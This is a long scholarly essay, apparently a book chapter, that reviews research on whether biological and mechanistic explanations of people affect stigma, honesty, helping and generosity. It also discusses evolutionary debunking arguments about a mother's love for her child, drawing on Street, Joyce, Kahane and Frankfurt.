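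Loughman and Haslam (2018), in *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder*, repeated the review for explanations that mention the brain, such as "chemical imbalance" or "brain disease", excluding those that mention only genes. They found seven suitable experiments. The table gives both reviews' results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A negative number means that the biological explanation reduced the reaction.

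| Reaction to the person | Any biogenetic explanation (28 experiments) | Brain-based explanation (7 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | −0.32 | −0.24 (not statistically significant) |
| Seeing the person as dangerous | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Wanting social distance | No typical effect | 0.22 |
| Pessimism about recovery | 0.26 | 0.32 |

All these effects are modest. A *g* of −0.32 for blame means that about 63 per cent of the comparison group blame the patient more than the average person who reads a biogenetic explanation does. Most people in the two groups would give similar answers.

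Loughman and Haslam conclude that brain-based explanations, unlike biogenetic ones in general, do not reduce blame. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Only four of the experiments measured blame, and the margin of error runs from a large reduction (−0.73) to a small increase (0.26), which easily includes the reduction Kvaale and colleagues found. The two reviews are not independent either, because 17 of the 26 articles Loughman and Haslam used were already in the earlier one. All seven of their experiments compared a brain-based explanation with a psychosocial one, so the limit Lebowitz and Ahn acknowledged applies too.

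A second review from 2013 covered 25 surveys comparing people who already believe in biological causes with people who don't. Believers blamed patients somewhat less (a correlation of −0.19) and were very slightly more likely to see them as dangerous (0.09). The correlation with wanting distance from patients was close to zero (0.05). Loughman and Haslam also analysed 19 surveys about brain-based explanations and found no statistically significant overall link with stigma. These associations are so weak that knowing whether someone believes in chemical imbalances is almost no help in predicting how they treat people with depression.

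Studies have found little evidence, though, that biological beliefs make the public more welcoming. *Comparison of the Effects of a Genetic, a Mild Encephalitis*, an experiment on explanations of schizophrenia, reviews earlier studies and reports that in nearly all of them these beliefs either went with a greater desire for social distance or made no significant difference.

### Attitudes over two decades

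Surveys that repeated the same questions over the years provide another test, because biological explanations became much more popular from the 1990s onwards. Bernice Pescosolido, a sociologist at Indiana University, and her colleagues used American surveys from 1996, 2006 and 2018. Interviewers described a person with symptoms of schizophrenia, depression or alcohol dependence, and asked respondents what had caused the problem and whether they would be willing to work with the person, live next door, or have the person marry into the family.

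Between 1996 and 2006, more Americans came to attribute mental illness to neurobiological causes and to recommend treatment, but they were no more willing to have people with mental illness in their lives. Loughman and Haslam cite a review of trends in several countries that found a similar pattern from 1990 to 2006. Acceptance of people with depression did not change, and acceptance of people with schizophrenia fell.

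In the American survey of 2018, respondents were clearly more willing than in 2006 to work with, socialise with or live near someone with depression. They were no more accepting of people with schizophrenia, and more of them thought such a person was likely to be violent. *Putting yourself in the shoes of others* (Schomerus, Kummetat and colleagues, 2024) also describes attitudes to the two conditions as diverging over recent decades, with stigma growing for schizophrenia.

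Trends like these have many possible causes, including celebrities talking about their depression and news reports about violent crime. They do not show that biological explanations made people more hostile to schizophrenia. But chemical imbalance remained a very common explanation of depression while attitudes to the illness improved, so a biological explanation does not prevent the public from becoming more accepting.

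### The idea of a different kind of person

Haslam and his colleague Erlend Kvaale proposed the mixed-blessings model to explain why biogenetic explanations of mental illness reduce blame but increase fear. According to the model, people who hear such an explanation conclude that the patient could not control his symptoms, so they blame him less. But they also become more prone to essentialism, the belief that members of a category share a hidden, fixed nature that makes them what they are. They then see the patient as a different kind of person who will never change, and believe the stereotypes about that kind. As a result, they keep away from him, expect him not to recover, and suspect that he is dangerous.

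If the model is right, mechanistic explanations do not in themselves cause the fear. Neuroscientists think the brain processes involved in depression are continuous with normal ones, span large networks, and change with experience, so they do not see depression as a fixed inner nature. The public may instead picture something more like a broken part.

Ahn makes the same point in Medical Xpress (2014), saying biology should be understood as "something that's part of all human experience" and not as what sets patients apart. Her point resembles Strawson's argument that determinism cannot exempt anybody because it applies to everybody. A neurologist who explains a depressed man's tears by his amygdala could explain his wife's laughter the same way. Someone who hears such explanations only about illness may wrongly conclude that illness means the brain has taken over from the person.

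Some experiments have tried to separate the biology of depression from the idea that it is fixed. Kemp, Lickel and Deacon (2014) gave depressed volunteers a sham cheek-swab test and told half of them that it showed a serotonin deficiency. Those volunteers were less optimistic about recovering and less confident that they could control their moods than those told their serotonin was normal. Lebowitz, Ahn and Nolen-Hoeksema (2013) showed depressed people a short video explaining that genes and brain chemistry are malleable and interact with experience. Viewers became less pessimistic because the video gave them a fuller and more accurate account of the biology.

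This is good evidence that people can accept a mechanistic explanation of depression without despairing. But the volunteers were judging their own prospects, so it does not show that the same video would make a neighbour more willing to socialise with them.

Pessimism also does not explain the clinicians' reaction very well. In their second and third studies, Lebowitz and Ahn found that when the explanation was biological, clinicians expected medication to work better and psychotherapy to work less well, but still felt less compassion for the patients. Since they did not consider the patients incurable, at least one other factor must have contributed. Ignorance of the brain is also an unlikely cause, since psychiatrists know that the brain changes with experience and they reacted in the same way as their colleagues.

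### The missing person

Lebowitz and Ahn suspect that the clinicians had begun to see the patients as systems of interacting parts. In *Using Personification and Agency Reorientation to Reduce Mental-Health Clinicians' Stigmatizing Attitudes* (2015), they report testing a remedy in an experiment with 216 American clinicians. "Personification" meant drawing attention to the patient as an individual, and "agency reorientation" to the patient's ability to make choices and act on them. Clinicians then wanted less social distance from a person with depression.

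The result suggests that clinicians can recover some of what a biological description leaves out if someone reminds them of it. However, it concerns distance, not compassion, and depression may be the easier case because the public has become more accepting of it than of schizophrenia.

Psychiatric News (2020) reports an experiment in which some people watched a brief video of a patient with schizophrenia, others read a description, and a control group did neither. Those who watched the video scored lower than the control group on all five measures of stigma, and lower than the readers on three, including social distance. Byrnes's hypothesis would predict this, since a face and a voice can trigger reactions that a written description may not.

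In another experiment, people watched the same man describe either his recovery from schizophrenia or his acute symptoms. The symptoms video aroused more sympathy, but sympathetic viewers did not think better of him or want to be closer to him. The recovery video improved viewers' impressions of him and reduced the distance they wanted from him, and these effects lasted up to two weeks. An explanation that increased pity while making the patient seem beyond recovery could therefore appear helpful or harmful, depending on whether researchers measured sympathy or desire for distance.

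Schomerus and colleagues approach the same problem through what they call relatability, or how far people feel they can relate to someone with a given condition. They developed an eight-item relatability scale to learn how much it explains why people want more distance from someone with schizophrenia than from someone with depression. Almost everyone has been sad, but few people have heard a voice commenting on what they are doing, and psychiatrists have traditionally described the symptoms of schizophrenia as especially hard to relate to.

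Relatability could also explain why a life story helps. A clinician who reads that other children bullied a patient can remember what it was like to be laughed at. She can't remember what low serotonin is like, even if hers has been low, because nobody feels a serotonin level. If so, the problem with the biological passage is that it gives a reader nothing to imagine, and adding something she can imagine should help without removing any of the biology. A small addition may not be enough, since in Study 3 one bereavement among four biological causes did not make up the difference.

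### Whether the patient seems in control

Loughman and Haslam thought explanations about the brain might do less harm than explanations about genes, because people may see brains as more changeable, but they made no prediction. They found that the harm was at least as great, and they offer two possible reasons. One is that the public thinks of brain abnormalities as fixed, perhaps by analogy with dementia. The other, an alternative to essentialism, is that people think of the brain as the source of free will. They would then see a man with a faulty brain as not in charge of what he does, so they would expect him to be unpredictable and keep their distance, whether or not they thought his condition was permanent.

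These possibilities call for different remedies. If people believe that the condition is permanent, telling them that brains change should help. If they believe that the patient has no control over himself, this might not reassure them, and they would need to hear what he can decide and do, as in the trial of agency reorientation. Researchers have not yet compared the two remedies directly. The second belief also explains why less blame and more fear so often occur together, since people who think a patient can't help what he does excuse his past behavior but worry about what he will do next.

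## What people do when they doubt free will or the self

Someone who thinks that a faulty brain has taken away a patient's free will is judging one person, but someone who comes to believe that free will is an illusion must deny it to everybody, himself included. Philosophers disagree about how this belief would affect behaviour. Saul Smilansky thinks that morality would lose its basis, while Pereboom, Joshua Greene and others expect people to become less vengeful. In 2008 psychologists began testing these predictions by giving volunteers arguments against free will and observing their behaviour. Other researchers have asked whether people who doubt that they have a lasting self are kinder, as Parfit's report and Śāntideva's verses would suggest.

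### Cheating, helping and punishing

The first experiments were about honesty. In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) had 30 undergraduates read one of two passages from Francis Crick's *The Astonishing Hypothesis*. One claimed that most scientists now regard free will as an illusion, and the other discussed consciousness without mentioning free will. Each student then did 20 sums in their head, such as 1 + 8 + 18 − 12 + 19 − 7 + 17 − 2 + 8 − 4. The experimenters said that a programming fault would make the answer appear on the screen unless the student pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know who had pressed it. In fact the computer counted the presses. Students who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear on 14 of the 20 sums on average, and the others on about 10.

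In that task a student could cheat by doing nothing, so the passage might have made people passive rather than dishonest. Vohs and Schooler therefore ran a second experiment with 122 undergraduates, in which cheating took some effort. One group spent a minute on each of 15 statements such as "Ultimately, we are biological computers". A second group read statements in favour of free will, and a third read neutral facts about things like sugar cane. All three groups then worked on 15 problems from practice papers for a graduate admissions test, earning a dollar for each correct answer. The experimenter pretended to be called away and told the students to mark their own answers, shred the sheets and take what they had earned from an envelope of coins. In two further groups she marked the answers herself, which showed how well students really performed.

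The participants who read deterministic statements and paid themselves took more money than the other four groups, which did not differ from one another. Reading statements in favour of free will did not make participants more honest than reading facts about sugar cane.

Both results were weaker than they first looked. In the first experiment, the published averages and spreads imply a *t* of about 2.4, not the 3.04 that Vohs and Schooler reported, though chance alone would still produce a gap that large only about once in forty times. In the second, they knew only the total that each group of two to five students took, so one greedy student could have raised the average for several honest ones. They later issued a version with corrected statistics, which fit an analysis that counts each group once. In that version, the overall difference between the five conditions narrowly missed the usual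 threshold for significance (p = 0.068), but the difference between the deterministic condition and the rest was still significant (p = 0.01).

Cheating in a laboratory is only loosely related to care. *Prosocial benefits of feeling free* (Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall, 2009) studied helping and aggression, which are more closely related. People who had read statements against free will said they were less willing to help others in a range of situations. In another experiment, people who had read similar statements served more hot sauce to a stranger who, they had been told, disliked spicy food. A third study did not try to change anyone's beliefs, and found that people who already doubted free will were less helpful.

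Azim Shariff and colleagues reported a more welcome effect in a 2014 paper subtitled "A Mechanistic View of Human Nature Reduces Retribution". People who read Crick's passage recommended about five years in prison for a fictional killer, while other readers recommended about ten. Students also became less keen on retribution after taking an undergraduate neuroscience course. The course is the closest this research comes to testing real mechanistic knowledge rather than a page of argument, but students choose their courses, so something else about them may have mattered.

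If all these findings were sound, doubting free will would weaken two parts of care. People would resent wrongdoers less, which most people would want, but they would also do less for a stranger in need.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla repeated the first cheating experiment in 2015 and found no effect. Perhaps the volunteers had found Crick's prose hard to follow, or the questionnaire had measured their beliefs badly. *Many Labs 5*, a project in which many laboratories repeat a study to a plan agreed in advance, tested both explanations with 621 people. Some took part in a close copy of the experiment, and others in a version with an easier text and a better questionnaire. The changes made no difference. Across both versions, the gap in cheating was 0.076 standard deviations, and the margin of error extended no higher than 0.22. Vohs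 and Schooler's published averages imply a gap of nearly 0.9.

The texts in *Many Labs 5* did not change people's belief in free will either, so arguably they did not test whether weakening that belief leads to cheating. But volunteers who believed less in free will, for whatever reason, were no more likely to cheat.

In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020) ran five studies with a total of 2,499 people, the largest with 982. They also mostly failed to reproduce the effect, and concluded that shifting beliefs about free will is harder than earlier researchers had implied.

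The broadest check is a meta-analysis, *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (2022), by Oliver Genschow, Emiel Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, who had helped start this line of research. It covers 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished and included to counter publication bias. The table gives the main results as Hedges' *g*. A positive number means that people exposed to arguments against free will showed more of what was measured.

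| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average effect (*g*) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |

The arguments change people's beliefs by about as much as biogenetic explanations change blame. The figure for antisocial behaviour is weak support for Smilansky because it comes mainly from small experiments, while the large ones tended to find nothing. Small studies reach significance only when their results are extreme, so this pattern usually means that less striking small studies are missing. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for this, the estimate fell to zero. The estimates for cheating and punishment also fell to zero, but the correction is unreliable with so few experiments.

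Genschow and colleagues checked whether experiments that had demonstrably shifted belief found larger effects on behaviour, since a defender of the original findings could say that an experiment cannot change behaviour if it fails to change beliefs. The effect on antisocial behaviour was no larger in those experiments (0.30) than in the others (0.37). The effect on cheating did seem larger (0.94 against 0.02), but three of the four results behind the 0.94 came from Vohs and Schooler's own paper.

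Shariff's result on punishment has held up slightly better than the one on cheating, since the average effect is at least in the same direction, but its margin of error includes zero. Genschow and colleagues also cite a later experiment in which professional judges read arguments against free will. Their belief in it weakened, but their judgments stayed the same. In the sentencing experiment with American trial judges, testimony about one offender's biology did lead to a shorter sentence. These results fit Strawson's point that a thesis about everyone exempts nobody, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results differed.

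### What survives

Some links between belief in free will and behaviour hold up when researchers measure people's beliefs without trying to change them. Genschow and colleagues report that believers in free will reliably favour harsher retribution. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* (2024), another paper from Genschow's group, revisited the work on helping in five studies with 1,467 people and found that those who believed in free will were more helpful. FORRT, an organisation that keeps a public record of replications, lists this as a successful replication of Baumeister and colleagues. The paper does replicate the correlation, but it does not support the more alarming claim that arguing people out of free will makes them less helpful.

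Damien Crone and Neil Levy had looked for a similar correlation and reached the opposite conclusion, that believers in free will are not nicer people, according to Why Evolution Is True's *New study* (2018). So even the correlation may depend on who is surveyed and what counts as nice.

The 2024 paper also found that helping was most closely associated with dualism, the belief that the mind is separate from the body. This is a problem for the view that mechanistic understanding is harmless, because a mechanistic account of people denies dualism. But religion could explain the association, since dualists are often religious, and religious communities ask their members to help and give them opportunities to do so. The meta-analysis offers some support for this explanation. The arguments against free will weakened belief in dualism about as much as belief in free will (0.29 versus 0.25 on the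 same questionnaire), but did not reliably change how people behaved.

Genschow, Davide Rigoni and Marcel Brass reported in 2017 that belief in free will makes people more likely to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. Felix Holzmeister and colleagues repeated an online experiment from that paper in 2024, and FORRT lists the replication as successful. If a woman who has lost her job snaps at a friend, a friend with less belief in free will should be a little quicker to think of the lost job and slower to conclude that she is bad-tempered. This changes how the friend explains the remark, but may not lead her to act more kindly.

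It is still unclear whether doubting free will makes people less grateful. A 2014 paper by Michael MacKenzie with Vohs and Baumeister, two psychologists from the original studies, reported that it does. But Genschow and colleagues had too few studies of gratitude to assess the result, which comes from the same period and uses the same methods as the findings on cheating.

Some surprising results favour sceptics about free will. In a Belgian experiment from 2017, by Emilie Caspar and colleagues, volunteers could earn a little money by giving each other real electric shocks. Among women, but not men, those who had first read a text in favour of neural determinism gave fewer shocks and were less vindictive. The blog post *A new paper suggesting that belief in determinism makes you more empathic* (Why Evolution Is True, 2017) quotes the researchers' report that the two groups did not differ in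 their empathy scores, so its title overstates the result. An effect that appears in only one sex, without a prior reason to expect it there, is quite likely to be a fluke. Given the history of the cheating studies, it would be inconsistent to trust this one because its moral is more attractive.

### Generosity and the future self

Parfit's argument that people are only loosely connected to their future selves also implies that someone who expects to change considerably over ten years should mind less about giving away what they would have enjoyed later. Daniel Bartels, Trevor Kvaran and Shaun Nichols tested this in "Selfless Giving" (2013). They measured how far people expected their defining psychological features, such as their beliefs, values and life goals, to last, and in some cases tried to change that expectation. In three of the four studies people made charity decisions that could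 cost them real money, and in the fourth they made hypothetical choices about sharing with people they loved. Those who expected more change in themselves gave more.

This is the best experimental support for the widening view, and it concerns the relevant belief, but it leaves unclear whether concern for others grew. People who give money to charity won't have it later. Someone who cares less about his future self therefore minds giving it away less, and can give more without caring any more about the recipients. His concern for them has grown only relative to his concern for his own future. Parfit's young smoker, who cared little about his later self, would also give more readily out of next year's income than out of this evening's.

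Other work on the same belief is less encouraging. Bartels and Oleg Urminsky found in 2011 that people who feel less connected to their future selves are more impatient to spend. Hal Hershfield, Taya Cohen and Leigh Thompson reported in 2012 that such people are also more inclined to lie, make false promises and cheat, and that prompting people to think about their future selves made them disapprove of unethical conduct more. These results are compatible with the more encouraging ones, because someone who cares less about his future has less to lose by donating, and also less to lose by telling a lie that may be discovered next month. Feeling less connected to one's future self seems to make both generosity and dishonesty easier, and the belief alone does not determine which effect matters more in a given case.

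### The monks who feared death

Few of the people in these studies had thought much about personal identity beforehand, but Buddhist monks have. "Death and the Self" (2018), by Nichols, Nina Strohminger, Tage Rai and Jay Garfield, compared Tibetan monastics with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Hindus and Westerners. The lay Buddhists are a useful comparison because they grew up with much the same religion but without the monks' training in its philosophy.

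On several measures, the monastics denied a continuing self more strongly than the other groups did. The researchers therefore predicted that the monastics would fear death less and be more generous. Parfit had found his own view of the self consoling in this way, and Buddhist teachers have long promised similar benefits.

The researchers tested generosity by asking people whether they would give up extra time to live so that someone else could live longer. Their answers showed how much they valued extra time for themselves compared with extra time for someone else. If Śāntideva is right that suffering has no owner, a monk should have no special reason to keep the extra time, and should give it up whenever it would do the other person more good.

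The monastics did the reverse. They reported more fear of death than any other group and were the least willing to give up the slower death for someone else. The researchers said this surprised them.

These were answers to a hypothetical question, and a monk who has given up marriage and income may be generous in ways the question did not cover. Religion could also explain the result even if the doctrine had not failed. Tibetan Buddhists teach that a human life is a rare chance to make progress towards awakening, that a bad rebirth may follow it, and that people should reflect on death often so as not to waste that chance. A monk who had absorbed these teachings might fear death more than an American who seldom thinks about it, and might believe that his remaining months were worth more than a layman's. Monasteries may also attract people who are unusually afraid of death. A survey done at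 one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

None of them helps the widening view much, however. If the monks valued their own time so highly because of what they could do with it, they were reasoning as people with a personal stake in their future. Yet they accepted the doctrine that should have removed that stake more firmly than anyone else in the study.

### Avowing a doctrine and living by it

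Buddhist philosophers in the Tibetan tradition have their own explanation. They distinguish a mistaken view of the self, which people acquire from bad philosophy, from an innate habit of grasping at "me" and "mine", which animals and babies share. Argument can remove the mistaken view, but removing the habit takes years of meditation in which a practitioner repeatedly looks for the self in her own experience and fails to find it. A monk in one of the large Tibetan monasteries may spend most of his day memorising texts and debating, and do little of this meditation. On this account, he could win every argument about the self and still be as attached to his own life as anyone.

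The idea that practice changes people in ways that study does not is reasonable, but it can also serve as an excuse, because a believer can always say that a disappointing monk has not practised enough. There is a little evidence for it. Yair Dor-Ziderman and colleagues reported in 2025 that experienced meditators' brains responded to pairings of death with their own faces in a way that suggested acceptance, whereas the brains of people who did not meditate seemed to shut out the connection. This finding is relevant to fear of death but not to kindness.

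In 2013, Paul Condon and colleagues tested whether meditation makes people kinder. They sent 39 people who had finished an eight-week meditation course, or were waiting to take one, into a waiting room with one free chair. A woman on crutches then came in and leaned against the wall, while the others seated there, who worked for the researchers, ignored her. Half of those who had taken the course gave her their chair, compared with about one in six of those who had not.

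That difference is large, but the experiment was small and has a weakness common in this research. When Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil reviewed studies of meditation and social behaviour in 2018, they found that compassion increased only where the meditation teacher was also an author of the study, or where the comparison group was only waiting to take the course. People who spend eight weeks in a friendly class may become kinder for reasons unrelated to their view of the self. Even if the training works, it seems to change what people notice and how they respond, and it is not clear that the no-self doctrine contributes anything.

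Research on free will shows the same gap between stating a view and living by it. If the woman's friend had read Crick on the bus, she would agree a little more on a questionnaire that choice is an illusion. But Crick doesn't explain what to do when she opens the kitchen door and sees the woman crying. Her response would depend on what she saw, her affection for the woman and habits older than any opinion she holds about neurons. Genschow and colleagues suggest something similar when they note that people may hold firm moral views about cheating regardless of what they think about free will. The new belief also fades quickly, as the effect on belief was larger when researchers measured it at once (−0.38) than at the end of the session (−0.21).

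This counts against the version of the erosion view on which a general belief in determinism is enough to damage care, because that belief can change without any detectable loss of honesty or helpfulness. A defender can fairly reply that the experiments tested the effect of a page of text, and that a person who heard the message for years might come to see others in its terms. Genschow and colleagues allow for this. People's beliefs moved most (−0.79) when they read an argument and then a series of statements repeating it, though these studies always compared them with people given messages in favour of free will, which exaggerates the change.

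If repetition does the damage, the danger comes from a daily habit of seeing people as mechanisms, and the belief that they are mechanisms is only an excuse for it. A husband who thinks about cortisol whenever his wife complains could do so while firmly believing in free will, and a determinist who listens to her would avoid the problem.

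## Learning where one's own caring came from

People can also apply a mechanistic explanation to their own caring. A mother might read that natural selection gave humans the tendency to love their children, and that the hormone oxytocin helps this love begin. She might then wonder whether she has a reason to love her son or whether chemistry and ancestry simply made her love him.

Biologists call the evolutionary part of her explanation kin selection. A gene that makes mothers help their children can spread even though helping can mean having fewer children later, because each child has an even chance of carrying a copy of it. In the 1960s the biologist William Hamilton expressed this as a rule that selection favours helping a relative when *rB* > *C*. *C* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, *B* is the number the relative gains, and *r* measures how closely the two are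 related. For a mother and child *r* is ½, so a tendency to help can spread if the child gains more than twice what the mother loses. Oxytocin helps explain how a particular mother comes to have these feelings. Her body releases it during birth and breastfeeding, and in rats and sheep it helps set off mothering, though its part in human love is less certain.

Neither explanation mentions anything about the boy that would make him worth loving. Someone could therefore use them in a debunking argument, which is an argument that an attitude loses its justification because of what caused it:

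1. Natural selection and oxytocin would have produced the mother's love for her son whether or not he was worth loving.
2. If the cause of an attitude would have produced it whether or not its object had value, the attitude is unjustified.
3. So the mother's love for her son is unjustified.

Every attitude has causes, so having a cause cannot by itself discredit it. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because a painful skin disease made him loathe himself. Even if that were true, readers would still have to judge the reasons Marx gave. A cause discredits a belief when both the cause has no connection with the truth, as with a coin flip, and the belief has no better support. Love looks vulnerable on both counts. The mother can give reasons for choosing her son's school, but if someone asks why she loves him, she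 will soon have nothing to add.

### Street and Joyce

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, begins with judgements that people in very different societies share, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. A creature that took kinship as a reason to harm someone would attack its own young and leave few descendants. Street thinks natural selection shaped simpler tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, rather than the judgements themselves. These tendencies then influenced what people judged once they could use language and reflect. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's children was sometimes called for, and the mothers might not resent it.

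Street uses this history against realists, who believe that some things are valuable independently of what anyone values or would value on reflection. Realists have to say how natural selection is related to these independent truths. If there is no relation, relying on evolved judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which could arrive only by luck. Reflection would not fix this, because people can only test their judgements about value against other judgements about value, and evolution has influenced those too.

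Realists can reply that evolution led people toward true beliefs about value, because ancestors who saw what was really valuable survived better. Street considers this bad science. Biologists have to suppose that there were cliffs and fires, which killed those who failed to notice them, to explain why people can detect such things. But they can explain why mothers value their children just by saying that mothers who did so left more descendants, and the explanation is no better if they add that the mothers were right.

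Street finds it far-fetched that the mothers were wrong, so she rejects realism. On her view, value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things, and a person's judgement is true if it would survive scrutiny in light of her other values. A mother's love would almost certainly survive, so the mother can accept the whole evolutionary explanation of it and go on loving her child.

Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), draws a more sceptical conclusion about a narrower range of attitudes. He compares the moral sense to a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns that her belief came from the pill, which would have produced it whoever won, should suspend that belief until she finds evidence for it. Joyce thinks people have no such evidence for moral beliefs, although he suggests they might keep moral language as a useful fiction. His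 argument applies only to judgements about what people must do regardless of what they want. It gives the mother no reason to doubt her tenderness, but it does give her reason to doubt her belief that the boy's father did wrong by abandoning him.

Both arguments depend on premise 1, and critics have attacked the biology behind it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the hypotheses that Street and Joyce use to explain morality. This criticism may be sound for morality in general, but it helps the mother less, because natural selection explains a tendency to love one's children about as plausibly as it explains any human attitude. Kahane adds that debunking does not require any particular evolutionary story to be true. If an attitude arose through random genetic drift instead of selection, its origin would have even less to do with the truth.

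The mother can also object to premise 1 on the grounds that any baby would have been worth loving. If the midwife had handed her a different baby, she would probably have loved that one just as much, which seems to show that her love has little to do with who her son is. But the other baby could also have suffered, thrived and grown attached to her. To show that her love ignores value, the debunker has to describe a baby who isn't worth loving, and it is hard to see what such a baby would be like. Street would answer that the mother relies on the very attitudes in question when she judges that all babies are worth loving. That is true, but nobody can judge what is worth loving without relying on some attitude. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realists along related lines. He argues that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already had, whether a certain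 claim about value is true or false.

### Discrediting only some moral feelings

Joshua Greene and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer use evolutionary explanations more selectively. Most people think it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man in front of it to save the five. Greene suggests that because violence at close quarters is very old, our ancestors evolved a strong reaction against it, but not against killing someone by pulling a lever. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. Both conclude that people should distrust the reaction and pay more attention to how many people live.

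Greene applies similar reasoning to distance. Perhaps we feel little for starving children in other countries only because our ancestors never had contact with people so far away. If so, he finds it uncomfortable to admit this and still insist that it is all right to ignore those children. Here debunking supports the widening view, since learning where our concern came from would give us a reason to extend it.

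Kahane replies that the same explanation covers our concern for the child next door. People could remove the inconsistency by caring about both children or about neither, and Greene's argument does not settle which. An egoist could say that he sacrifices his own interests only because an accident of evolution made him sensitive to other people's troubles, and that he finds this uncomfortable too. But natural selection also explains why he cares about himself, so his argument counts equally against his self-concern.

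Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued that evolution cannot discredit impartial concern for everyone, because natural selection would not have favoured it. Kahane thinks that this argument achieves little if impartial concern is an extension of the concern for relatives and friends that evolution did produce. He imagines a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his garden. Someone tells him that his garden is nothing special and that he ought to count all the grass in the world. If counting the grass in his garden is pointless, so is counting the rest. In *Evolution and impartiality*, Kahane (2014) presents a dilemma. If the evolutionary argument succeeds against partiality, it also undermines the conviction that suffering is bad, which utilitarians need. If they can defend that conviction, the argument against partiality fails.

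The mother could use this against anyone who tells her to love her son less. He would have to appeal to something else she values, such as her sleep, her career or the welfare of all children, and evolution helped shape those values too. If the argument discredits all values, it gives her no reason to change. Kahane makes a similar point to people who fear that evolution implies that nothing matters: "If nothing matters then it doesn't matter that nothing matters."

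She is not entirely safe from debunking, though. Kahane doubts that evolution fully explains every value, since values differ so much between cultures and over time. A debunker might therefore discredit only the values that evolution influenced most, and love for one's own children would be among the first to go. Kahane thinks very many values would still be lost, including some of the most basic, and what remained might look stranger than anything utilitarians propose.

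### Whether love has any truth to lose

Premise 2 treats love as if it were a belief. A belief can be false, and we can ask whether the process that produced it leads to true beliefs. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that passions do not represent the world. On his view, a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, as when someone loves a pen friend whom a swindler invented. The mother's love does not rest on a false belief of this kind, because her son exists and is much as she thinks he is.

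On this view, some of what accompanies her love can still be undermined. Kahane mentions a doting mother who would admire whatever her son did. Her belief that he is admirable does not depend on what he is like, and she ought to give it up once she realises this. A mother who learns that parents routinely overrate their children has a reason to doubt that her son is the best pianist in his class, but she can still love him if he plays badly.

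The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt went further in *The Reasons of Love* (2004). He held that people do not need to see value in something before they love it, and that what they love becomes valuable to them because they love it. When he asked himself whether his children were worthy of his love, he was inclined to reject the question, because his love had never been based on an assessment of them. On this view, if the mother loves her son, his cold feet are a reason for her to get up and find a blanket. She needs no reason for loving him, so an argument that she lacks one does not undermine her love.

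Critics reply that Frankfurt makes love too independent of its object. On his account, a man who devoted himself to counting grass might have reasons as good as the mother's. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that love does respond to a reason, the relationship. The mother's reason would be that the boy is her son. That reason also seems to survive debunking, since learning about oxytocin does not make him any less her son. A debunker can still ask why that relationship should matter.

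Street's discussion of pain shows a drawback of protecting love in this way. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they still feel the same sensation but that it no longer bothers them. Street argues that a sensation counts as pain partly because the creature having it is inclined to want it to stop, so the badness of pain depends on that reaction. A baby with earache therefore has his own reason to want relief, even though he has no plans for the pain to disrupt. But Street discusses only the sufferer's reasons. On a view like hers, the mother has a reason to help because she cares about the baby.

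Suppose a stranger in the same railway carriage feels nothing for the baby, and no amount of reflection would change that. Realists can say he has failed to see something important. Someone who thinks all reasons depend on attitudes has to accept that he may not be making a mistake. This view doesn't undermine the mother's love, but it means she can't claim that everyone has a reason to share some of her concern.

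### Origins that speak in an attitude's favour

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that learning where a value came from could strengthen a person's confidence in it. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) he imagined a simple society whose members depend on one another for information, such as where a predator went. Everyone gains if people tell the truth, but each person is sometimes tempted to lie. If people valued honesty only when it benefited them, nobody could rely on them when it mattered most, so the society needs members who value honesty for its own sake. Someone who learns this understands what honesty is good for and has no reason to value it less.

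In *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), Matthieu Queloz calls a practice self-effacing if it serves its purpose only because the people engaged in it have other motives. Parental love seems to fit. A baby needs years of care and cannot return any of it, so a mother who looked after him only while it benefited her would probably give up in the first difficult month. If only love for his own sake could keep him alive, the explanation of why she loves him also explains why she should not treat that love as a means to something else.

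This defends love as something people need, but it cannot show that the boy has a value independent of everyone's attitudes. It also depends on whether a person accepts that need. The mother may not care how many copies of her genes survive, but she is glad that babies get looked after. Distrust of outsiders might have a similar history, since it may once have helped groups hold together. Someone who learns that about his own distrust may reasonably decide to get rid of it.

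### A gene's interest and a mother's motive

A mother who sits up all night with her feverish son wants his fever to come down, and the theory of kin selection doesn't contradict that. A colleague who tells her that she is really looking after her own genes has confused the reason a motive spread with the content of the motive. Biologists speak of a gene's "interests" as shorthand for whatever helps it to spread, but genes don't want anything.

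Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet nobody thinks a couple using contraception secretly want a baby. If the mother's real aim were to spread her genes, she would be eager to donate her eggs. Similarly, if the brain rewards sympathy, as Steven Byrnes proposes, the signal that taught her to want her son's happiness need not be what she wants.

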